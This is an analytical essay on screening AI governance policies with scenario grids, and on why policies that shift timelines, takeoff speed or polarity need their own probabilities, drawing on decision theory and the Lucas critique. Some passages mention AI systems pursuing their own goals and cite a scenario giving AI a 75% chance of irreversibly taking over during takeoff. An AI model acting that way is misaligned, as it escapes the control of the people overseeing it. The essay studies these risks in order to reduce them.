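# How AI Policies Change the Timelines, Takeoff Speed and Number of Leading Developers They Are Judged Against

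## Scenario grids for screening AI policies

A scenario grid is a table of possible futures. To build one, an analyst picks a few important features of the world that nobody can forecast well, gives each two or three possible values, and makes a cell for every combination. The analyst then screens a policy by working out how it would do in each cell. If it does tolerably in most of them, the analyst can back it without knowing which future is coming, but if it works only in one corner of the grid, its supporters have to argue that those are the futures to expect.

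People who work on AI policy took up the method largely because forecasting has worked poorly for them. Corin Katzke reviews the evidence in a post on scenario planning for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy. AI experts give widely different answers, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts on the Metaculus platform narrowly beat chance according to one analysis, though another was more favorable. Forecasters with strong track records debated AI extinction risk with subject experts for months, but the two groups' views did not converge. Katzke still wants forecasts, but only after a screen shows that a policy works in some cells and fails in others. Forecasters can then be asked which of those cells are more likely.

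### The axes

The grid's axes are the features an analyst crosses. Four of them come up constantly in AI policy. Compute is rarely an axis itself, but it influences several of the four.

Timelines are how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of capability, and the choice of level can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Anyone who sees "long timelines" in a grid therefore needs to know which level of capability is meant.

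Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from a stated level of capability to a much higher one. It is separate from timelines, at least in principle. AI might match human programmers in two years and then take another ten to outdo the best scientists, or it might take fifteen years to match the programmers and only a few more months to outdo the scientists.

Polarity describes whether one developer or state leads in advanced AI (a unipolar world) or several are close together (a multipolar world). *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, combines polarity (centralised or decentralised development) with the speed of progress (fast or gradual). CFG offers the scenarios to policymakers for testing their plans.

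Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build a powerful AI system that reliably does what its makers intend. It ranges from cases where the methods developers already use are enough to cases where no method works and any sufficiently capable system ends up pursuing its own goals.

Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run AI. Its growth has driven much of the progress so far. According to Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the compute behind the most advanced systems doubled every six months over the preceding decade. Governments can limit compute by capping the size of training runs or restricting chip sales, so it is one of the main ways a policy could affect timelines, takeoff speed and polarity.

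### Crossing two axes

Katzke builds a small example out of two lists that other people had drawn up for their own purposes.

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, set out three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, in a piece for economic policymakers. In the first, business as usual, AI automates some tasks and workers move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the other two, AI comes to perform all human work, over twenty years in one and within five in the other. Korinek gave each future a probability above 10 percent and advised governments to stress-test their economic and financial policies in all three.

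The other list comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the difficulty of AI safety into three levels. In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

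Crossed, the two lists give nine cells, which Katzke simply numbers:

| Safety difficulty | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Pessimistic | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Crossing timelines with alignment difficulty is useful because the effect of one can depend on the other. Cell 2 is not necessarily better than cell 3, even though most people who worry about AI would prefer twenty years to five and easy alignment to hard. Katzke notes that if alignment is easy, AI may be good on balance, and then sooner could be better than later.

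Each axis added to a grid multiplies the number of scenarios. Katzke estimates that analysts can reason through the cells one by one for grids of up to about four to six axes. Hua and Belfield, in a paper on EU competition law that Katzke discusses, chose features that would have produced 486 combinations, and sensibly evaluated the law against each feature separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features, enough for about 15 million scenarios, and used expert judgments and a computer to reduce them to four. Most analysts who want to screen a policy by hand therefore use only two or three axes and have to treat everything else about the future as background.

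The assumptions shared by all scenarios change over time. By October 2024, in slides for the Joint Vienna Institute titled *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek had shortened the fastest scenario from five years to between three and five. In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund ran a scenario exercise with Korinek's research initiative. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two scenarios, which both assume rapid progress at the frontier and differ only in how fast the economy adopts the technology. Two years earlier, the whole analysis had depended on varying the speed of that progress.

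Katzke's post draws a distinction that deserves more space than it gets there. Some features of the world are close to fixed, such as whatever relationship holds between general intelligence and agency, while people are actively trying to change others, such as whether international safety standards exist. The same feature can also be fixed for one actor and changeable for another. A finance ministry redesigning its income tax can take the arrival date of AGI as given, since its tax changes won't shift that date much, so Korinek's columns suit it well. They are much less suitable for a government that controls the supply of advanced chips. Korinek's article lists regulation and chip supply bottlenecks among the things that could slow the rollout of AGI.

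The problem already arises within the nine cells. Anthropic says that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, part of its response would be to help direct collective effort toward halting AI progress while safety research catches up. A world's row would prompt this response, which would move the world to a different column if it succeeded.

### The Convergence Analysis strategy table

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), which extends work at Convergence Analysis, gives a fuller example of a screen by comparing three broad strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep responsible developers ahead, and those developers use their lead to build and spread defensive technology, with no single project in control. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a coalition of allies nationalizes or nearly nationalizes its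 AI companies and speeds up AI development to reach a dominant position first. Under a global moratorium, states limit training compute or control hardware to slow or stop frontier development everywhere above some level of capability until safety and governance have caught up.

They measure timelines to transformative AI, meaning systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. A short timeline is under 5 years, a medium one is 5 to 20, and a long one is over 20. They rate alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques are enough, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. At levels 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental are enough. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or has no solution.

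Martin and colleagues present the result as a heat map with gradual boundaries. Condensed into nine cells, their conclusions come to roughly this:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage; a moratorium if timelines are extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions; a case for strategic advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
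| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative development |

Martin and colleagues argue that cooperation needs time, because regulations have to mature and defensive technology has to spread through society, and that on very short timelines the incentives to race or defect are too strong. They favor strategic advantage when alignment is manageable but events are moving fast, since a single dominant project can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. When alignment is very hard, they favor a moratorium, because whoever builds the system would lose control of it. They also favor a moratorium on extremely short timelines (their example is 2027), even if alignment is fairly easy, because a world with so little warning would face serious misuse and conflict anyway. If there are more than twenty years left, they prefer cooperation at every level of difficulty,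 because researchers may find safer approaches and it would be too soon to campaign for a moratorium now.

The grid's boundaries are not sharp, and Martin and colleagues' case for strategic advantage is not entirely consistent. They describe it in one place as more important when alignment is easier, and in another as the choice for somewhat short timelines as alignment gets harder. They say the most work remains in the middle row.

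Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle, with cooperative development the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest. They also assume that good-faith engagement with China is possible, that strong evidence of danger could bring about an effective slowdown, and that regulators could write rules that effectively compel safety testing. Finally, they assume a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they call unrealistic but adopt to isolate the effect of the two axes. Someone who thinks strategic advantage would lead to a world war should still dislike it, only somewhat less in the cells that suit it.

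These assumptions limit what readers can conclude from the table. It ranks the strategies assuming that each could happen, and a moratorium's rank depends heavily on that assumption. Martin and colleagues say that a failed attempt at a moratorium may be much worse than no attempt, because if the most cautious developers slow down the most, the others catch up.

Martin and colleagues discuss takeoff speed but fold it into timelines instead of giving it a separate axis. They argue that, given the current state of AI, longer timelines to transformative AI generally mean slower takeoff. Cooperative development works best when takeoff is slow, while strategic advantage is better suited to a fast takeoff. They call the case of a moratorium "somewhat paradoxical" because fast takeoff is the main reason to want one, but it also takes away the time states need to agree on a moratorium and set up enforcement.

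Polarity has no axis either, because it is part of the strategies themselves. Strategic advantage is a plan for a single leader, and cooperative development is a plan for several. CFG instead treats polarity as a feature of the future against which to test policies, though its own stories blur this distinction. In "Big AI", government policy helps move the world toward the centralised end of the axis. A run of deepfake crises pushes the United States toward restricting openly released models, investors demand closed systems, and a few dominant firms consolidate control.

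### What "short timelines" means once a policy is in force

Martin and colleagues recommend a moratorium mainly where timelines are short or medium. They define its purpose as buying time, so if it works, timelines are no longer short.

Suppose an analyst expects transformative AI in four years and puts alignment at difficulty level 9. The best strategy in the table for that case is a moratorium. Suppose also that states agree to a twenty-year moratorium, the length proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Martin and colleagues cite, and that it holds. Transformative AI is now more than twenty years away, which falls in the long-timeline column, where cooperative development is the best strategy at every level of difficulty. Someone reading the table literally would conclude that the moratorium is no longer the right strategy and lift it. That would be a mistake, because the timeline is long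 only as a result of the moratorium, and lifting it would put transformative AI about four years away again.

Strategic advantage has the opposite problem. Martin and colleagues warn that a government that adopts it too early, while timelines are still long, may speed up AI progress and worsen competition between states without gaining its advantage any sooner. That government would have moved the world from the right of the table toward the left, where strategic advantage scores better. An official who checked the table again a few years later would find that the decision to race looked sound, even though the race had created the conditions that seemed to justify it.

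Martin and colleagues note that their strategies affect timelines, as a caveat to one strategy and as the whole aim of another. But their heat map only shows each strategy's score in the cell where the world starts, not the cell where it ends up.

Treating takeoff speed as part of timelines makes this worse. Long timelines may well go with slow takeoff when progress toward transformative AI is naturally slow, but they need not when a policy causes the delay. Martin and colleagues point out that if hardware keeps improving during a moratorium while frontier research stands still, lifting the restrictions could bring very rapid advances, as developers run new algorithms on much faster chips. Their table has no cell for this combination of long timelines and fast takeoff, because they assumed that long timelines would come with slow takeoff.

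A policy's score in the grid depends on what the timeline column heading means. Martin and colleagues define timelines as how long it will be until the AI systems in question exist, which leaves open what governments do in the meantime. The heading could mean the date to expect if nobody adopts any new policy. "Buying time" only makes sense on this reading, but the analyst still has to work out how each policy would change the world from that starting point. The heading could instead mean the date to expect with the policy in force. A moratorium that works could then never appear in the short-timelines column, and any score there would belong to moratoria that failed. Or the analyst may have taken the date from a published forecast. If the forecaster already allowed for some regulation, adding the policy on top counts part of its effect twice.

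Economists call a feature of the world exogenous if the policy under study leaves it alone, and endogenous if the policy changes it. Holding the grid's columns fixed is a fair simplification for the finance ministry's income tax. It is much harder to defend for pauses, compute caps, export controls and agreements between developers, several of which are meant to change when advanced AI arrives, how fast it improves or who gets there first. An analyst who holds the columns fixed may rank such policies in the wrong order. How should analysts screen a policy that can change the timelines, takeoff speed and number of leading developers it is judged against?

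## Why scoring policies on fixed axes can pick the wrong one

An analyst who wants one overall score for a policy multiplies its score in each cell by the chance of that cell and adds up the results. When the axes are fixed, the same chances apply to every policy on the list. The value of a policy *a* is then

V(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where *s* is a cell, P(s) is the chance that the world ends up there, u(a, s) is how well things go if governments adopt *a* and the world ends up in *s*, and Σ means adding up over all the cells. If a policy can change where the world ends up, each policy needs its own set of chances:

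V(a) = Σ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

P(s if a) is the chance that the world would end up in cell *s* if governments adopted *a*. Both sums use the same scores, so an analyst can score every cell of the grid correctly and still rank the policies in the wrong order. Ignoring probabilities and looking for a policy that does well in most cells doesn't help, because the analyst is still comparing policies column by column, as though they all led to the same column.

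### A pause that is better in every cell

Suppose the grid has a single axis, takeoff speed, and the analyst has to compare a pause in frontier AI development with no pause. The entries are invented chances of a safe outcome:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 90% | 50% |
| No pause | 80% | 40% |

At even odds of slow and fast takeoff, the pause scores 70% and no pause scores 60%. The pause is ten points ahead in both columns, so it stays ten points ahead whatever the odds, provided they are the same for both policies. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on forecasting takeoff speed, which nobody does well.

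Now suppose that the odds are even only if there is no pause, and that a pause would raise the chance of fast takeoff to 80%. The pause then scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, so no pause is the better policy, still at 60%. The two policies would tie if a pause raised the chance of fast takeoff to 75%. A pause could also make fast takeoff less likely. If it lowered the chance to 30%, the pause would score 78% and lead by 18 points, rather than the 10 an analyst would calculate by holding the axis fixed.

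The four entries are the same in all of these cases, so the analyst can't tell from the grid which one is real.

### Acts and states

Decision theorists have known about this problem for decades. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a choice as a list of acts the chooser can perform and a list of states the world might be in, with an outcome for each combination, as in a scenario grid. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this layout with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy, and she describes the states as conditions outside the chooser's control.

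*Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter by Titelbaum, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when they think there is a 30% chance of rain. Getting wet would lower their utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome, by 10 units. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day would lower it by 1. On average, they would lose 3 units by leaving the umbrella at home and 0.7 by taking it, so they should take it. The calculation can use 30% for both acts because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

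Savage's theory implies that we should prefer one act to another if it has a better outcome in every state, which Titelbaum calls the Dominance Principle. The principle is attractive for screening policies under deep uncertainty because it requires no probabilities, but it can lead to bad choices when the act affects which state occurs. Titelbaum borrows an example from Paul Weirich in which a student reasons that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. In Titelbaum's numbers, passing is worth 20 without studying and 18 with it, and failing is worth −3 without studying and −5 with it. Not studying is two units better either way. But passing is worth 23 units more than failing, so studying is the better choice if it raises the chance of passing by more than about nine percentage points (2 divided by 23).

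Savage recognized this limit and required that the acts and states be independent of each other. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, has a section on the problem called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". Jeffrey's example is nuclear disarmament. War is less terrible between countries that have disarmed, and peace is better without nuclear weapons around, so disarming seems better whether or not war comes. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes the extra premise that Jeffrey says this argument needs: "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of nuclear deterrence denies exactly that. Titelbaum puts numbers on the disagreement, for a country whose rival will copy whatever it does:

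| | Value if war | Value if peace | Chance of war | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% | −30 |

Disarming is 50 units better in each state but 20 units worse overall. This doesn't settle the case for deterrence, because the chances of war used here are the deterrence supporter's own estimates. Supporters of disarmament can still defend their argument by showing that the chance of war is the same either way, for instance because nuclear weapons raise the risk of accidental war as much as they lower the risk of deliberate war. Similarly, supporters of the pause can argue that it would leave the chance of fast takeoff below 75%, but they can't make their case by pointing to the two columns again.

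Savage's theory calls for another remedy, which is to choose different states. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, give the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Savage would use the smoker's physiological propensity to react to smoking as the state, rather than the natural choice of life span, because quitting affects life span. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, likewise notes that Savage's theory gives the right answers if the acts have no causal influence on the states.

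An analyst can do the same for the pause by asking how takeoff would respond to it. One set of chances that fits the example, with even odds if there is no pause and an 80% chance of fast takeoff if there is one, is this:

| How takeoff responds | Chance | Safe outcome with a pause | Safe outcome with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow either way | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Fast only if there is a pause | 30% | 50% | 80% |
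| Fast either way | 50% | 50% | 40% |

The totals are 58% and 60%, as before, but the pause is no longer better in every state. It does 30 points worse in worlds where takeoff is fast only because of the pause, a comparison missing from the original grid.

However, Steele and Stefánsson point out that whoever draws up the states must already have a view on which of them are independent of the acts. The 30% in the middle row is an estimate of how much a pause affects takeoff, so the analyst still has to make that estimate after redrawing the grid. Jeffrey instead kept the natural states and let their probabilities differ from act to act. Most policy analysts will find this approach easier, since their readers already know what fast takeoff is.

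### When the ranking flips

How large does the shift have to be? Take a policy *a* and an alternative *b*. The difference between their true scores has two parts:

V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(s if b) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] + Σ [P(s if a) − P(s if b)] × u(a, s)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because the P(s if b) × u(a, s) terms cancel and leave the two policies' scores. The first sum is the gain within cells, which is all that a fixed-axis screen measures if the analyst uses the odds that hold under *b*. The second sum is the effect of moving between cells.

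With only two cells, the formula is simple. Call the rise in the chance of fast takeoff the shift, and call the difference between the policy's scores under slow and fast takeoff the gap. Then

V(a) − V(b) = gain − shift × gap

The ranking flips when the shift multiplied by the gap is greater than the gain. For the pause, the gain is 10 points and the gap is 40, so the ranking flips only if the shift is more than 25 percentage points, from 50% to above 75%. If the pause were only 2 points better in each column, with the same gap, a shift of more than 5 percentage points would be enough.

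Scenario grids are especially prone to this problem. Analysts choose axes they think matter a great deal to the outcome, so outcomes tend to differ widely between cells. They may differ much less between serious rival policies within a cell.

The same condition can also show that fixed axes are good enough. An analyst may have no good estimate of the shift but still be confident that it is below 10 percentage points. With the pause's numbers, a shift of that size would remove at most 4 of the 10 points, so the pause would stay ahead.

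### Four errors

The invented pause shows false dominance, where a policy is better in every cell but worse overall. The error is easy to overlook because the analyst seems to have avoided the hard part of forecasting which cell the world will be in. Forecasting more carefully won't reveal the error unless the analyst makes a separate forecast for each policy.

Other policies do most of their good by changing timelines, takeoff speed or the number of leading developers, and scoring on fixed axes gives them no credit for this. Suppose a rule would lower the chance of fast takeoff from 50% to 20% but make a safe outcome three points less likely at either speed, perhaps because compliance takes staff away from safety research. The chance of a safe outcome would be 77% under slow takeoff and 37% under fast takeoff, compared with 80% and 40% without the rule. An analyst who kept the odds of fast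 takeoff at 50% would reject the rule, because it would score 57% overall against 60% for no rule. But the rule makes slow takeoff more likely, so the overall chance of a safe outcome with it is actually 69%.

A policy can also score highest because of a scenario that it makes unlikely. Suppose a government is choosing between racing ahead in AI and cooperating with other states. Racing gives an 80% chance of a safe outcome if the country keeps a clear lead, but 40% if several countries end up close together. Cooperating gives 60% and 55%. The country is well ahead, and the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that it will stay there, so racing scores 72% and cooperating scores 59%. But if racing prompts rivals to build up their own programs and cuts the chance of a clear lead to 30%, it scores 52%, which is worse than cooperating. A moratorium in Convergence Analysis's strategy table also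 ends the scenario in which it is recommended, so it should be scored on the scenario it leads to.

Finally, a policy may lead to a world that isn't on the grid. Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of collapsing into a secret race, with only a 20% chance of a safe outcome, and otherwise leaves slow and fast takeoff equally likely. The pause then scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, so it no longer beats having no pause. An analyst with only two columns would have to leave out the secret race or put it in a column where it doesn't belong. To catch this quickly, the analyst can add up the chances of the listed cells separately for each policy. Here they total 100% without a pause but only 80% with one.

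### What a policy causes and what its adoption reveals

P(s if a) is easy to confuse with the ordinary conditional probability P(s given a), which is the chance that someone should assign to *s* on learning that governments have adopted *a*. The two differ when something else influences both the adoption and the outcome. Governments are more likely to pause AI development in alarming situations, so news of a pause is evidence that things were already going badly.

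Suppose that half of all possible worlds are alarming and have an 80% chance of fast takeoff, while the other half are calm and have a 20% chance. Governments pause in 80% of the alarming worlds and 20% of the calm ones, and pausing has no effect on takeoff speed. Takeoff is then fast in 68% of the worlds with a pause and 32% of those without one. An analyst who puts these figures into the sum gets a 63% chance of a safe outcome with a pause and 67% without one, and so rejects the pause. Yet the pause raises the chance of a safe outcome by ten percentage points wherever governments try it, and the correct scores are 70% with a pause and 60% without one.

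Jeffrey's formula used ordinary conditional probabilities, so it has this weakness. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses a hypothesis the statistician R. A. Fisher raised in 1959, that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to cancer, with smoking itself harmless. In Jeffrey's numbers, a person has a 30% chance of carrying the gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of smoking and a 20% chance of cancer, while other people have a 50% chance of smoking and a 1% chance of cancer. Smokers then have a 9.3% chance of cancer and nonsmokers a 2.5% chance. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but if Fisher had been right, quitting would have been evidence that a smoker didn't carry the gene and would have done nothing to prevent cancer.

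Causal decision theorists changed the formula to deal with such cases. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* explains a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which weights each state by the probability that it would hold if the chooser performed the act. P(s if a) means that probability here.

An analyst can often avoid the confusion by separating worlds according to what governments would know when they decided. The pause scores 58% and no pause 48% in the alarming worlds above, while in the calm worlds the pause scores 82% and no pause 72%. Jeffrey similarly works out what a smoker should prefer if sure of having the gene, and then if sure of not having it. On Fisher's hypothesis, the smoker should prefer to keep smoking in both cases.

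People who aren't choosing the policy may still want the ordinary conditional probability. A company preparing for a future in which governments have paused AI development should take the pause as a sign of trouble. Analysts who borrow forecasts therefore have to find out which question the forecasters answered, because "How fast will takeoff be if there is a pause?" could mean either how fast to expect takeoff to be after learning that a pause has happened, or how fast a pause would make it.

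### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar dispute over models of whole economies. They estimated these models from past data and then ran them under alternative policies to see which worked best. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons are meaningless unless the model's structure stays the same when the policy changes. He argued that it generally won't, because the equations describe decisions by households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do.

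One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment or output. In a simple version, sellers can see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, sellers partly mistake this for a rise in the relative price of what they sell, and they produce more. As long as average inflation stays roughly constant, the data show a stable relationship between higher inflation and higher output. But if a government accepts permanently higher inflation in the hope of permanently higher output, sellers come to expect the inflation. They then stop mistaking it for a rise in their relative price, and output goes back to its trend.

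In Lucas's account, therefore, a policy works in two ways. It changes things like taxes directly, and it changes how people respond to everything else. The second effect can make a policy better or worse than it seemed. For example, Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might stimulate investment several times as much as an earlier study had estimated, once he accounted for firms' expectations about future credits.

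The critique also applies to AI policy because takeoff speed and the number of leading developers depend on people's decisions. A company that expects a compute cap to end in two years will plan differently from one that expects it to last. Past trends in AI progress come from a period when developers didn't expect a compute cap at all.

Even economists haven't settled how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews conflicting findings. Lindé found in 2001 that a standard test can't detect the problem in small samples. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, and doubted that weak tests could explain the result. McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that the Phillips curve seems flatter in the data because central banks have become better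 at stabilizing inflation. If they are right, monetary policy changed the relationship that economists were using to judge it.

Small policy changes may be safe to analyze with a fixed model. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that past relationships remain a usable guide if an intervention is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice a change in policy. By that standard, an analyst can reasonably hold the axes fixed for a minor reporting rule, but not for a pause of several years, which every developer would notice at once. Lucas was more skeptical that behavior would change slowly enough to ignore. Some policies, such as an income tax surcharge known to be temporary, change behavior immediately, and even slow changes belong in a policy's assessment.

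### Changing the odds and changing what governments learn

Researchers in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best decision under given constraints, also study endogenous uncertainty. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Feng, Feng and Zhang, 2020) describes two main types. In the first, a decision changes the probability of an outcome. For example, a company can make high demand more likely by cutting its price. In the second, a decision affects when an uncertain quantity comes into being or when its value becomes known. For example, an oil company can't know the size of an oilfield until it starts drilling, but drilling doesn't change the size.

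Zhang and Feng (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, also distinguish between an uncertain quantity coming into existence and its value becoming known. If a company never launches a product, the product has no demand to be uncertain about. Similarly, how fast developers would catch up after a pause is only a real question in worlds that have had a pause. An analyst who drew up the grid with no policy in mind could easily leave this question out.

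Zhang and Feng also stress that learning doesn't alter the underlying odds. A pause might give researchers time to find out how hard alignment is, which wouldn't make it easier but could help governments choose a better policy. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Deploying a powerful system gives a 90% chance of a safe outcome if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard, while holding the system back gives 50% either way. With no further information, either choice gives a 50% chance of a safe outcome. If a pause reveals which case holds, governments can deploy the system in the easy case and hold it back in the hard one, which raises the average chance to 70%.

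An analyst can capture this benefit on fixed axes by scoring each cell by what governments would do with the information. Also lowering the probability that alignment is hard would be a mistake, unless the research would produce better methods too. But if a pause makes slow or fast takeoff more likely, adjusting the scores under each will not show that change.

A planner who ignores how their choices affect uncertainty can miss the best option. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives the example of a trip across a road network where any road could turn out to be up to 50% longer than expected. The route with the shortest expected length, 95, could turn out to be as long as 127. A cautious planner would choose a route with a slightly longer expected length that can't exceed about 110. If the planner can also ensure that one road is at most 10%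 longer than expected, the best choice is a third route, with a worst case of about 108.

Nohadani and Sharma prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They say researchers had paid the problem little attention largely because of such computational difficulties. Analysts screening AI policies don't face these difficulties. For three policies and nine cells, they need 27 probabilities, and the arithmetic takes a few minutes once they have them.

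## Working out which axes a policy can move

Giving each policy its own set of probabilities means estimating many more numbers, but an analyst can skip this for any axis the policy doesn't affect. The analyst therefore starts by asking, for each axis, whether this actor could shift it by adopting this policy. The answer depends on the actor because, as Katzke pointed out for Convergence Analysis, one actor may be able to change a feature that another cannot.

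### What four actors can move

If one developer stops work while others continue, it delays advanced AI only until another gets as far as it would have. Countries face the same limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese progress relies partly on training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and on algorithms that Americans discovered.

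By this estimate, the United States could gain a year or so at most by deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability ("pacing") on its own. With an agreement with China, it could gain years and perhaps decades. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the same group recommends but doesn't predict, action by both governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A leading lab acting alone can shorten timelines more easily than it can lengthen them, because finding a better training method brings advanced AI closer whatever its rivals do. It can also give up its lead by pausing, which changes the number of leading developers even if timelines hardly move.

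Governments have more ways to influence polarity. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues that limited compute holds them back and that loopholes in US export controls have helped them stay close to US labs. If so, the US government can change the number of leading developers by changing who gets chips.

A small funder can do little about any of this directly, but it can pay for things that a larger actor would need, such as tools for checking that countries are keeping to an agreement. A grant that raised the chance of a ten-year delay by a tenth of a percentage point would add about four days of expected delay. For most purposes the funder can treat timelines as fixed, but it shouldn't when the grant's whole purpose is to make that agreement more likely.

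| Actor | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Number of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small funder | Nearly fixed | Nearly fixed | Nearly fixed |
| Leading lab | Can shorten them; can lengthen them only until a rival catches up | Can change how much it uses AI in its own research | Can extend its lead or give it up |
| US government | Can lengthen them by about a year alone | Can restrict the use of AI in research at US companies | Can restrict chip sales and require better security |
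| US–China agreement | Can lengthen them by years or decades | Can slow takeoff, but may make it faster if the agreement collapses | Can hold back the leaders in both countries |

The table shows the most each actor could do. A US rule requiring companies to report safety incidents would probably move none of the three axes, even though the government that wrote it could move all of them.

### Alignment difficulty and the time available

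If alignment difficulty means whether a given training method produces a system that does what its makers intend, it seems to be the one axis that nobody can move, because that is a fact about the method. But on Martin and colleagues' scale, a problem counts as easy if current techniques can solve it. Once researchers turn an experimental method into a standard one, a problem it solves drops from level 6 to level 3 without having become any easier. A pause could therefore appear to lower alignment difficulty when it had only given researchers more time. Analysts can prevent this by tying the scale to a date, for example by defining the lowest levels as problems that 2026 techniques can solve.

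Even on a dated scale, the difficulty of alignment depends on what developers build. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government could limit the risk each company may run. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. Those systems may be easier to align than the ones companies would build in a race. A government may therefore be able to make alignment easier by changing which designs companies build, although it can't change how hard a given design is to align.

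Time is much easier to change. In an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed, and AI would have a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over. The project supposes that rules limiting risk could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Alignment is equally hard with or without the rules, but the rules give people longer to work on it and make companies take more precautions.

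The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment research. To account for this, an analyst can keep difficulty as a fixed axis and record extra time under timelines if it comes before takeoff, or under takeoff speed if it comes during takeoff.

### The causes beneath the axes

A government can change takeoff speed only indirectly, such as by limiting chips or what companies do with them. Katzke describes a model by Clarke and colleagues that maps how 26 features of the world influence each other and the chance of catastrophe. In such a model, an analyst can represent a policy as a change to one feature and trace the consequences. Katzke calls the approach fragile, since a simple diagram is unlikely to capture such a complex situation.

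Timelines, takeoff speed and polarity depend largely on five causes: the growth of compute, progress in software, the share of compute that developers use for research, AI's own contribution to that research, and the spread of models and methods to rivals.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned several of these into a model. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it:

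effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

If better algorithms let developers train the same system with half the compute, effective compute doubles, just as it would if they bought twice as many chips. Physical compute is the money spent on the largest training run multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Effective compute is therefore the product of algorithmic efficiency, spending and compute per dollar, so their growth rates add.

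Takeoff in this model runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Its length is roughly a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute ÷ average growth in effective compute

Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. The evidence was thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two orders of magnitude, while the improvement from one language model to the next suggested about five.

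Growth in human investment alone would cover about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful simulation that still left out AI's contribution gave about twelve years. With AI automating part of the research and the wider economy, the time fell to about five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median gap was about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff about three years, which implies an average speed of a little over one order of magnitude a year.

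Based on these figures, a rule that kept AI out of AI research would remove most of what shortened takeoff from twelve years to five, even if it didn't affect chip supplies.

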